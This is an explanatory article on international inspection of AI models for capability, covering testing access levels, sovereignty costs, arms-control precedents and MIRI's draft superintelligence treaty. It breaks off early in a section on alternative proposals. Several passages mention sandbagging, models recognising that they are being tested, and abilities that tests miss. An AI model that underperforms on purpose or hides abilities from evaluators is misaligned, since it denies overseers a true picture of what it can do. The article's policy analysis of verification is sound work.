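# International inspection of AI models for capability and its sovereignty costs

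## What it means to inspect an AI model for capability

An international capability inspection is a test of an AI model by a body that answers to more than one state, to find out whether the model's abilities exceed a level the states have agreed not to pass. No body with that power exists yet. Proposals for one borrow from existing inspections of nuclear material and chemical weapons, and usually accompany proposals to ban or slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people at nearly everything.

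The idea goes back to OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), in which company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would eventually need an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Work below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and the agency would leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. The proposal does not explain how to measure capability, or who would settle the dispute if a government rejected the result.

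A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A capability test is a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, that a tester runs on a model to estimate what it can do. The score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that the tester uses to bring out the model's full ability. The same model may fail at a task when the tester only asks a question, but succeed when the tester lets it run code and try again. Success is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have an ability that the tester did not find.

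### Why limit capability and not compute

A limit on training compute is easier to check, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, a building and a lot of electricity. Some treaty drafts set their main limits in FLOP for this reason. But as researchers find better algorithms, the same amount of compute yields a more capable model, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time.

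*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the range of published estimates as threefold to sixtyfold. If states leave a compute limit unchanged for three years, a training run at the limit will then produce a model that would have required 27 times as much compute at signing at the low rate, or 216,000 times as much at the high rate. States can keep lowering the limit, but each cut brings smaller clusters under monitoring, and monitoring would become impractical if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

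An actual cap on compute would probably slow the drift without stopping it, though it is less clear how fast the drift would continue. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured progress to the growth of compute itself. Some innovations help mainly at large scale, so a cap on scale would also limit part of the gain. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common scale of ability, found that ability still rose steadily each year among models with similar training compute. The research behind new algorithms also takes little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed even if no developer had been allowed more than eight H100 chips,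 a standard data-centre processor.

Reasoning models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that this can add new capabilities with no new training run for anyone to detect.

A capability limit avoids all this because it applies to what the model can do, however the developer achieved it. But capability is much harder to measure than compute, and inspectors can only test a model once it exists, by which time someone may have copied the weights. Testing saved versions from partway through training would help, but it would also give inspectors access to a training run that the developer has not finished.

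### The four steps of an inspection

Inspecting an AI model for capability takes four steps, any of which can fail even if the others work. First, a state or company declares the model. The inspectorate, the body that carries out tests and visits, then establishes that the model it is inspecting is the one in use. Next it runs its tests, and finally someone judges the result.

A declaration covers only what the state chooses to report. Tests can support the claim that a declared model is under the limit, but they cannot show that no other model exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) counts proving a negative among the main difficulties of any AI agreement. To look for undeclared models, an inspectorate would need a way to track chips or the right to carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites where another party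 suspects a breach.

The model's identity matters because a state could hand over a weaker version and keep the stronger one running. The versions could also differ without any intent to deceive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that a model may change so much during a month of testing that the tested version differs from the one the company releases. The tools that Harack and colleagues list include a registry of models and a fingerprint, which is a short value computed from the weights. An inspector could check the fingerprint by attestation, a signed statement from the chip showing which software it is running.

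Testers seldom get much time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about one week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Unlike most testers invited by a company, an inspectorate would also face a host with a strong reason to make the model look weak. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and Harack and colleagues class it as an open problem.

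Adjudication is the procedure that decides whether a disputed finding stands and what follows from it. It is necessary because a test produces a score with a margin of error, but compliance with a treaty is a yes-or-no question. Someone has to decide whether a model that scores just below the threshold in a rushed test counts as compliant, and more testing does not settle who should decide.

### Levels of access

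How much a tester can learn depends on how much access the host allows. The first four rows below draw on the taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues. The last row adds access to the place where people build the model.

| Access | What a tester can learn | What the host exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | What a user can get out of the model; a minimum estimate of its ability | Little beyond the answers |
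| Queries with safeguards removed | Whether refusals were hiding an ability | A version that will assist an attacker, and the weak points of the safeguards |
| Further training, and the probabilities behind each answer | Abilities that prompting alone misses | Clues to the model's size and architecture; methods for undoing its safety training |
| Weights and internal activity | Hidden abilities and behaviour that questions do not bring out | In the worst case the weights, and so the model itself |
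| The facility, its staff, logs and code | Whether undeclared runs exist, and what research is under way | Research methods, computing capacity, and any military or intelligence work on the same machines |

A developer can let testers examine a model's internal activity without giving them a copy of the weights, either through an interface to its own servers or by inviting them to work on site. This lowers the risk of the weights getting out but doesn't remove it, since researchers have shown that parts of a model can leak through its outputs. Charnock and colleagues think that such measures, together with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and escorts, can likely keep the risks manageable. But they are writing about companies that invite outside evaluators, and a confidentiality agreement does little to restrain an inspector who reports to a rival state's intelligence service.

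*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes the deepest level of inspection, which it calls "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The commentary answers the objection that this would give away trade secrets by arguing that official access would change little, because states can already steal them through staff who change jobs, insiders who take bribes and insecure networks.

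That reply is somewhat persuasive for algorithms, but less so for everything else in the data centre. The same commentary suggests that if a country refused or revoked access, its rival could resort to sabotage, by poisoning training data or attacking the chips. An inspector who had spent a year in the data centre would know where it was vulnerable to such attacks.

### What a state gives up

A state that accepts inspection loses sovereignty in several ways, and a measure that reduces one of these losses can leave the others unchanged.

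- **Secrets:** the weights, the methods behind them, and whatever else an inspector sees on the way.
- **Control over who enters:** the state no longer decides alone which foreigners visit which buildings, and when.
- **Freedom to build:** the state may not develop a model above the limit, even for its own defence.
- **The final say on compliance:** an outside body can declare the state in breach when the state insists that it is not.

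A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator cannot read. In principle, it could let an inspectorate test a model without seeing its weights. That would help protect secrets and perhaps reduce the need for inspectors to enter facilities, but it would not restore the state's freedom to build models or its final authority.

### Why proof of compliance is dangerous to give

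The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have worked out the problem of secrets in the most detail. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), they ask why rivals run expensive arms races when they could often reach the same balance of power by agreement and save the money. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can make cheating visible by letting the other side inspect. A full explanation must also account for why states refuse inspection.

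In their model, the access that proves compliance also reveals weaknesses. One state may arm in secret while another watches and can respond with war, sanctions or arms of its own. Monitoring makes the watcher more likely to catch a breach, but it also improves the watcher's prospects in a conflict. A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is the minimum openness needed to keep cheating from being worthwhile. The security requirement is a maximum, above which the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. If what inspectors see had no military value, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting the breach, because monitoring could increase until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

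This example uses invented numbers and simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model by treating the danger of exposure as a fixed loss to the inspected state. Suppose a mutual capability limit is worth 10 to a state, compared with 0 for no agreement. If the state secretly builds a model above the limit and is not caught, it gains 40. If inspectors catch it, the agreement collapses and it gains 0. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 40 × (1 − *p*) on average, so the state complies only if this is 10 or less, which requires *p* to be at least 0.75. The state loses *e* from exposure whether or not it cheats, and it signs only if *e* is 10 or less.

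| Access | *p* | Average gain from cheating | Exposure cost *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.40 | 24 | 1 |
| Safeguards removed | 0.60 | 16 | 2 |
| Further training | 0.80 | 8 | 5 |
| Weights | 0.90 | 4 | 9 |
| Facility and staff | 0.95 | 2 | 14 |

Further training and access to the weights both work as inspection methods, because the state would not gain by cheating and can accept the exposure. If the same model also serves the state's intelligence agency, every exposure cost triples. Further training then has an exposure cost of 15, and the state refuses it. The state would still accept queries with safeguards removed, which have an exposure cost of 6, but cheating would then be worth 16 to it and compliance only 10, so its rival has no reason to sign.

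A more valuable undetected breach causes a similar problem. With the original exposure costs and an undetected breach worth 200, the probability of detection must reach 0.95. Only access to the facility provides that, at a cost of 14. This result is awkward for a ban on superintelligence because its supporters tend to believe that a breach would be decisive.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument against historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France to find out. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. Iraq had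 suspended those programmes by 1996, but the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Saddam's fear of inspection was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a hopeful precedent. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept the same from Soviet inspectors. The final deal relied on narrower visits and on a sensor at one factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

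These cases show that the trade-off was present, but they don't show that it decided the outcome everywhere. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, and Coe and Vaynman reply that the domestic quarrels are so bitter because the trade-off is severe. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. Some treaties can survive without it because rivals can watch from outside, by satellite or by spying. A limit on AI capability probably could not. As Harack and colleagues observe, a state cannot reliably observe the computations that another state runs, so verification depends on the other state's cooperation.

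Coe and Vaynman consider an international inspectorate as one solution. A third party gets the access and reports only whether the state is complying. This works if both sides trust the third party to report a breach and keep everything else secret, but past inspections in Iraq give an obvious reason to doubt that it would keep the rest secret.

### Three inspections or seven

A well-known dispute over how much inspection is enough arose in the negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958. The obstacle was underground testing, because seismographs could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site. By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering up to three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven.

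The American figure had been falling. According to the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents, it was 20 in the early 1960s, based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) described a drop from between 12 and 20 to between 8 and 10. Privately, he was willing to consider six or even five. Although the early number had some basis in seismology, the later ones seem to have come from bargaining.

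Khrushchev treated more than three inspections a year as tantamount to spying, and complained that the proposed controls would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party", as the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records. Kennedy offered safeguards against espionage while inspectors travelled to a site, but these did not address Khrushchev's real worry. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion of American motives had some basis, since Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

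Agreement on the number of inspections would not have been enough. The U.S. Department of State's history of the talks, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, lists disputes over the size of the area to be inspected, the nationality of the teams and the criteria for choosing which events to inspect. Moscow first wanted a veto over the system's operations, then proposed replacing the single head of the control commission with a council of three (one Western, one Communist, one neutral) who could act only unanimously. It eventually dropped both demands, but they show that the two sides disagreed about who could enter and who had the final say, as well as about protecting secrets. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could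 monitor the other from outside, but did not ban underground tests.

### The same problem with AI

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, opens his August 2026 article with those two numbers. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let a joint secretariat check the records. Daley argues that even this modest scheme sets off a loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what it shares, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of espionage.

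AI improves analysis for spies as much as for inspectors. A series of routine reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is. A state also has to consider what a rival might learn from today's records with future AI systems. Improvements in monitoring can therefore make a state less willing to accept it.

Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to trust their discretion. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. His scheme also requires less access than a capability inspection would, because it counts compute without examining the model, and Daley himself regards the warning this provides as a weaker bargain than a capability cap. Inspectors who test for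 capability need access to the model itself, often with its safeguards off, and what they learn about what it can do and where it fails is close to what a rival would most like to know. The sensor used under the 1987 missile treaty could answer the inspectors' question without revealing the secret, whereas the result of a capability test is itself part of what the state wants to keep secret.

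## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a complete draft of a treaty to halt AI development before anyone builds superintelligence. Each of its fifteen articles comes with a commentary and historical precedents. The researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that many of the draft's numbers are guesses. But the draft specifies details that OpenAI's 2023 proposal left open, including who may enter which building, how soon, and who may read the results.

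Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Supporting the treaty requires only the weaker claim that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, for decades if necessary.

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would set policy and approve challenge inspections. Below the council, an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and test models. Other states could join the treaty, but they would get a council seat only if the two founders admitted them.

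### Why the draft limits compute

Article II defines superintelligence by capability, as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspectorate could test a model against that definition, because a model that fell short might be hiding its ability and one that met it would be too dangerous to test. The rest of the treaty therefore makes little use of the definition. A presumption in the same article matters more. The coalition assumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to show only that a training run was too large and unauthorised.

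| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer declares the run, American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and the technical body may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exceptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. By the authors' count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so the treaty cannot recall them, but it can forbid large amounts of further training.

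Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that they would have preferred to limit capability. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. A capability test comes too late for their purpose, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train it, which requires much more invasive monitoring. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver should brake early because they know that the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

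The authors also favor numerical limits because they prevent arguments about wording. They cite as precedent a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

Better algorithms can weaken a compute limit suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites.

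This research ban is much harder to check than the training limit. The treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, because such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have needed no more than eight H100s, so a team could do a good deal of banned research on unmonitored chips. Testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes more chips and is easier to notice.

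### Where capability tests come in

No article sets a capability limit, but the technical body would test models. Under Article IV, a developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first submit its training code, data and a compute estimate. Two inspectors at the facility, one representing the United States and one representing China, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they may not take data or storage devices out of the building.

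The technical body may also require the developer to provide the finished model and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Article XIII allows the technical body to run tests at its own facilities, so a full copy of the model could leave the developer's premises even though inspectors are not allowed to take one away themselves.

If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The draft does not define "worrisome" and leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex. Each member of the Executive Council can also veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to pause. A Chinese developer therefore needs American consent to start a run, but China can veto an order to pause it, and the reverse is true for American developers. A developer in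 France or India needs the consent of both the United States and China, and its own government cannot veto a pause.

Tests under Article XIII instead help the coalition judge whether the limits are still low enough. The technical body's own officials run them on models that developers have trained within the limits. If officials found that a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP could automate much of AI research, and waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, could immediately lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to, say, 3 × 10²³ FLOP. After 30 days the change would lapse unless the United States and China both approved it. The developer would not be in breach, because it had followed the rules in force when it trained the model.

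This avoids some of the difficulty of judging compliance from a test score, but it leaves a large gap because Article XIII applies only to models created through declared training or further training. When the treaty took effect, the strongest models would be ones already trained with more compute than it allows. The article does not authorize the technical body to test those models unless someone trains them further.

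The authors thought this acceptable in 2025 because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence just by running. It has since become harder to accept. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

The same paper suggests another use for capability tests. If a treaty has frozen both compute and research, new models should not improve much, so a model that performs far better than its declared training would explain is a sign that someone has broken one of the rules. The idea is sensible, but Scher cautions that researchers cannot reliably predict how much ability a given training run should produce, which makes it hard to say when a gain is unexplained. Models also increasingly recognise that they are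 being tested. Scher concludes that a test result can justify further investigation but cannot provide definitive evidence, and that setting an upper bound on a model's abilities is not currently feasible.

### Who sees the results

Article XIII seems to provide for confidentiality. Governments may learn which tests the officials ran and receive a summary of the results. No state gets access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty describes the details as secret unless the Director-General thinks releasing them may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

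Article X sets a different rule for the United States and China. The technical body must give them all the information it receives or generates, including monitoring data and inspection results, without filtering or withholding anything. Article IV likewise requires it to share information about declared training runs with both states.

A lawyer might reconcile these articles by arguing that the specific rule about models overrides the general rule about information, so that Washington and Beijing would get full test reports but not the weights. This is probably close to the intended meaning. But the draft does not state which article prevails, and a checkpoint is certainly information that the technical body has received.

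If a French company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors review its code on site and decide whether it may begin. Halfway through training, the technical body can ask for a checkpoint and test how well the model can break into computer networks. France may get a summary, while the United States and China get the scores, the tasks the model failed and whatever the testers learned about its weaknesses, even if the company never agreed to share them.

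Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a harder case. Scher and colleagues hope it would declare itself bound by the treaty without formally joining, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Taiwan accepted Article IV as written, a Taiwanese developer would need permission from an inspector representing Beijing.

The treaty also exposes states to each other's intelligence services. Under Article X, each party promises not to interfere with the "national technical means" that others use to check compliance. In Cold War treaties this phrase mainly covered satellites and other remote sensing, but Article II adds cyber capabilities. The draft requires parties to use these means consistently with international law, which may rule out much hacking. It does not specify whether a state that blocks a foreign intrusion into a data centre would breach Article X.

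MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book, had stricter rules on secrecy. An International Superintelligence Agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself. If it found a violation, it would give all parties enough information to judge for themselves.

| | Version published with the book | November 2025 draft |
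|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with others possible later |
| Approval of a monitored training run | By the agency; silence for 30 days counts as approval | By American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Information about declared runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
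| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Finding of a violation | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |

The earlier version resembles the third-party inspectorate that Coe and Vaynman discuss, which works only if both rivals trust it. The November draft assumes that they would not trust it. Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China would insist on verification based on their own analysis, and they are probably right. The drawback is that what the technical body learns about one power goes directly to the other, the same exposure that makes states refuse inspection.

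### A dispute from Monday to Sunday

Suppose the United States has satellite images and a former employee's report suggesting that China is running 2,000 undeclared AI chips in a building in Sichuan. The case is invented, but the deadlines below come from Articles X and XI, assuming the first two both run from the day of the complaint.

| Time | What happens | What China can do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The United States notifies China, the Director-General and the council | |
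| Tuesday, 21:00 | The 36 hours for China to acknowledge the complaint run out | |
| Saturday, 09:00 | The 5 days for China to clarify run out | Give a vague answer |
| No deadline | The council considers the evidence and votes on a challenge inspection | Veto it |
| 24 hours after approval | China must open the site | Object to particular inspectors |
| No deadline | The council decides whether China broke the treaty | Veto the finding |

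On Saturday morning China replies that the building houses the army's weather computers. The United States does not believe this and takes the matter to the council, which can ask the technical body for documents or hold closed technical sessions. If both members approve an inspection at once, inspectors get access by 09:00 on Sunday. Until then, officials from other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, but these searches cannot stop files from being sent out over a network cable. Both China and the United States must have approved the inspectors, so the technical body tries to prevent delays by keeping lists of acceptable inspectors in advance.

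The draft treaty sets short deadlines so that states will wait for a ruling before acting on their own, but a training run may still pass the treaty's computing limit of 10²⁴ FLOP before inspectors arrive. By the draft's estimates of computing speed, 2,000 H100s would take a little under six days to perform that much computation. A run that began when the United States complained would pass the limit at about five o'clock on Sunday morning, four hours before the inspectors came in.

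That would be embarrassing, but probably not dangerous in itself. The limit is deliberately low, and with 2025 algorithms a model of that size would be weaker than many already in use. A run 100 times larger would take the same chips more than a year and a half. The deadlines are short enough to deal with small secret sites if algorithms stay roughly the same, which is another reason the treaty depends so heavily on its research ban.

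The United States could not repeat the process without limit, because Article X allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The United States demanded the same number in the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, but the draft gives no calculation for its figure.

### The veto and the use of force

The council has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. If China votes against being inspected, the 24-hour deadline never starts and no inspectors go in. The United States also cannot get a formal finding against China unless China votes for it.

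If the United States and China both suspected another state, such as Brazil, they could order an inspection through the council without giving Brazil a vote. If only one of them suspected Brazil, the other could block the inspection. If Brazil had evidence against the United States, it could ask for an inspection, but the United States could refuse.

The earlier version has a better procedure for this, but the two states that matter most are less likely to accept it. Its council of 15 can approve an inspection by majority vote, and the permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no veto. The United States would therefore have to let Russia and a group of elected states help decide whether foreign inspectors enter an American data centre. Scher and colleagues say the smaller council in the later version reflects geopolitical realities, and argue that fewer members can revise the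 treaty faster.

The lack of a neutral judge also has respectable precedents. The Cold War missile treaties between Washington and Moscow left each side to decide whether the other was complying. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after concluding that Russia was violating it. The unresolved dispute ended the treaty, but nobody had agreed in advance that such a dispute could justify an attack.

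Article XII of the MIRI draft allows a party to take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Force should be a last resort, and except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as sanctions. It must minimise harm to civilians, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop when the threat is gone. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression.

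A state does not need the council's approval to attack. The council reviews the attack afterwards, by consensus, so an attacker with a seat could veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. China could therefore veto the inspection in Sichuan but not an American attack on the building. The accuser would lose its best way to check its accusation but keep its authority to use force.

The presumption in Article II makes a mistaken finding even more dangerous. If an unauthorised run above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, a dispute about the size of a training run can become grounds for a strike. A surprisingly good score on a capability test is a reasonable basis for sending inspectors, but a state whose request for inspectors has failed may start to treat the score as grounds for a strike too.

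The institute argues in defence that states would attack in such circumstances whatever a treaty said, and that rules make restraint more likely. It considers the threat of force central to the treaty because it deters cheating. The threat also makes the veto less useful than it looks, since an innocent state would usually rather admit inspectors than risk an attack.

The history of Iraq weakens this defence. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which followed its obstruction of inspectors, as a precedent for protective actions. But on Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq had already suspended its weapons programmes by then, so the threat of force had failed to make a state that was innocent of the main charge cooperate fully. It is also hard to believe that a nuclear power would accept a strike on its territory as a treaty procedure, whatever it had promised.

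### Military and intelligence systems

The draft has no national-security exemption. Its training limits bind governments as well as companies, and any suspected site can face a challenge inspection. However, Article VII allows the technical body to treat sensitive facilities differently by relying more on automated monitoring, giving foreign inspectors less physical access and adding security rules for those who enter. The institute accepts that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but insists that someone must still verify that their data centres are not being used for dangerous AI work.

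This is a reasonable compromise, though it makes inspection weakest where a government would most likely hide a project. Scher and colleagues also worry that different rules for different sites could look unfair and damage support for the treaty.

Article VII requires a facility to switch off its AI chips if the site remains too secret for the technical body to get enough assurance about how they are used. Inspectors must be able to confirm that the chips stay off. An ordinary member would have to comply. Although the text exempts neither the United States nor China, either could apparently veto the decision, because the council's power to overrule the technical body has no exception for a member's own facilities.

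### Leaving the treaty

Article XV recognises a sovereign right to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised a country's supreme interests. This wording is standard in arms control, but the conditions attached to withdrawal are unusual. The country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either permanently disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment or send them abroad to a place the council approves. Other states may still take protective actions against it after it leaves.

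The draft treaty would require a withdrawing state to give up its AI hardware. This is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which it tested nuclear weapons. The requirement makes sense if superintelligence threatens everyone, because giving notice would not make a country less dangerous. But it leaves little of the right to withdraw. A state that believed its rival was cheating could leave in protest only by giving up its own hardware.

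A great power might not comply. If the United States left and kept its chips, the remaining members could either accept this or attack. Scher and colleagues discuss stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These would make withdrawal harder to abuse but would give a rival control over a large part of a country's economy.

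### Costs and objections

The institute acknowledges that its treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, ending the American lead in AI, risking leaks of sensitive information through verification, and hurting industry and financial markets. It also acknowledges that the treaty would create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, because governments would centralise AI hardware, monitor training and keep track of researchers.

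They reply to the last concern that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive to people who expect that outcome soon, but those who doubt it will mostly see the surveillance, which would start immediately. Scher acknowledges that governments could use some of the tools for checking a research ban to repress opponents or suppress legitimate science.

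A more practical objection is that states would cheat in places inspectors never visit. In the 2025 talk, Scher described how the United States and China might each hold back some chips before monitoring began and recruit a few leading scientists for a secret project. The treaty gives states 120 days to register their clusters, and large ones should be easy to find because they use as much electricity as a town. The authors are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

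The later paper calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find them. Tests of declared models would contribute little.

Delay makes a research ban harder to verify. While the research depends on a few thousand specialists, governments can interview them and track their employment. If AI systems can do the research, a violator needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher and colleagues judged that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it in late 2025, but warned that further progress could undermine it. By June 2026, Scher was uncertain how easy a research ban would be to verify, and saw reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

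The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks a halt is the wrong goal. It argued in July 2026 that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and proposed delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two positions are closer than they sound, because MIRI's halt is also meant to end once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and governments have dealt with dangers such as misuse and the concentration of power. But MIRI declines to set a date because it does not know how long the technical work would take.

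The most common objection is that no government would agree to the treaty. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss, and that it helps to have a text ready. The draft includes a gradual path that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration and limited exchanges of information, and adds binding limits only later. Abecassis, one of its authors, has since compared the agreement to a defensive military alliance and pointed to former enemies that joined forces against an urgent common threat.

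The comparison explains why rivals might sign, but such allies usually agree on who the enemy is. Under the treaty, each would watch the other for signs that it was about to build what both had promised to prevent.

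## Proposals that rely on national testers or leave military AI out

MIRI's draft would require the United States and China to let each other's inspectors approve training runs, which neither may ever accept. Three other plans would require less. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave model testing to national institutes. Under a 2023 certification plan, inspectors would assess a country's regulators rather than its models, and military AI would be excluded. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an international agency that would check computing sites while national authorities test the models.

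To compare these proposals, suppose a Canadian company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Government testers find that it is good at spotting flaws in software, but they accept it because it refuses to help attackers and the company guards the weights well. A year later, Canada's defence ministry takes a copy, removes the refusals and trains it further on classified records of network intrusions. The extra training takes 10²³ FLOP, or 0.02% of the original compute. A hundred H100 chips could do it in just under 12 days, according to the MIRI draft's estimates of computing speed.

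### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, first proposed this treaty in *Time* magazine in November 2024. The article, also published online as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, asked countries including the United States and China to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would decide how close was too close. One reader objected that this meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop.

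Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turned the idea into a list of provisions. A compute threshold would determine which models need oversight, and the institutes would set and revise it. Scholefield and colleagues suggest no figure, but the thresholds in the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of those proposals would let an international laboratory build models that nobody else may build. Scholefield and colleagues reject this exemption.

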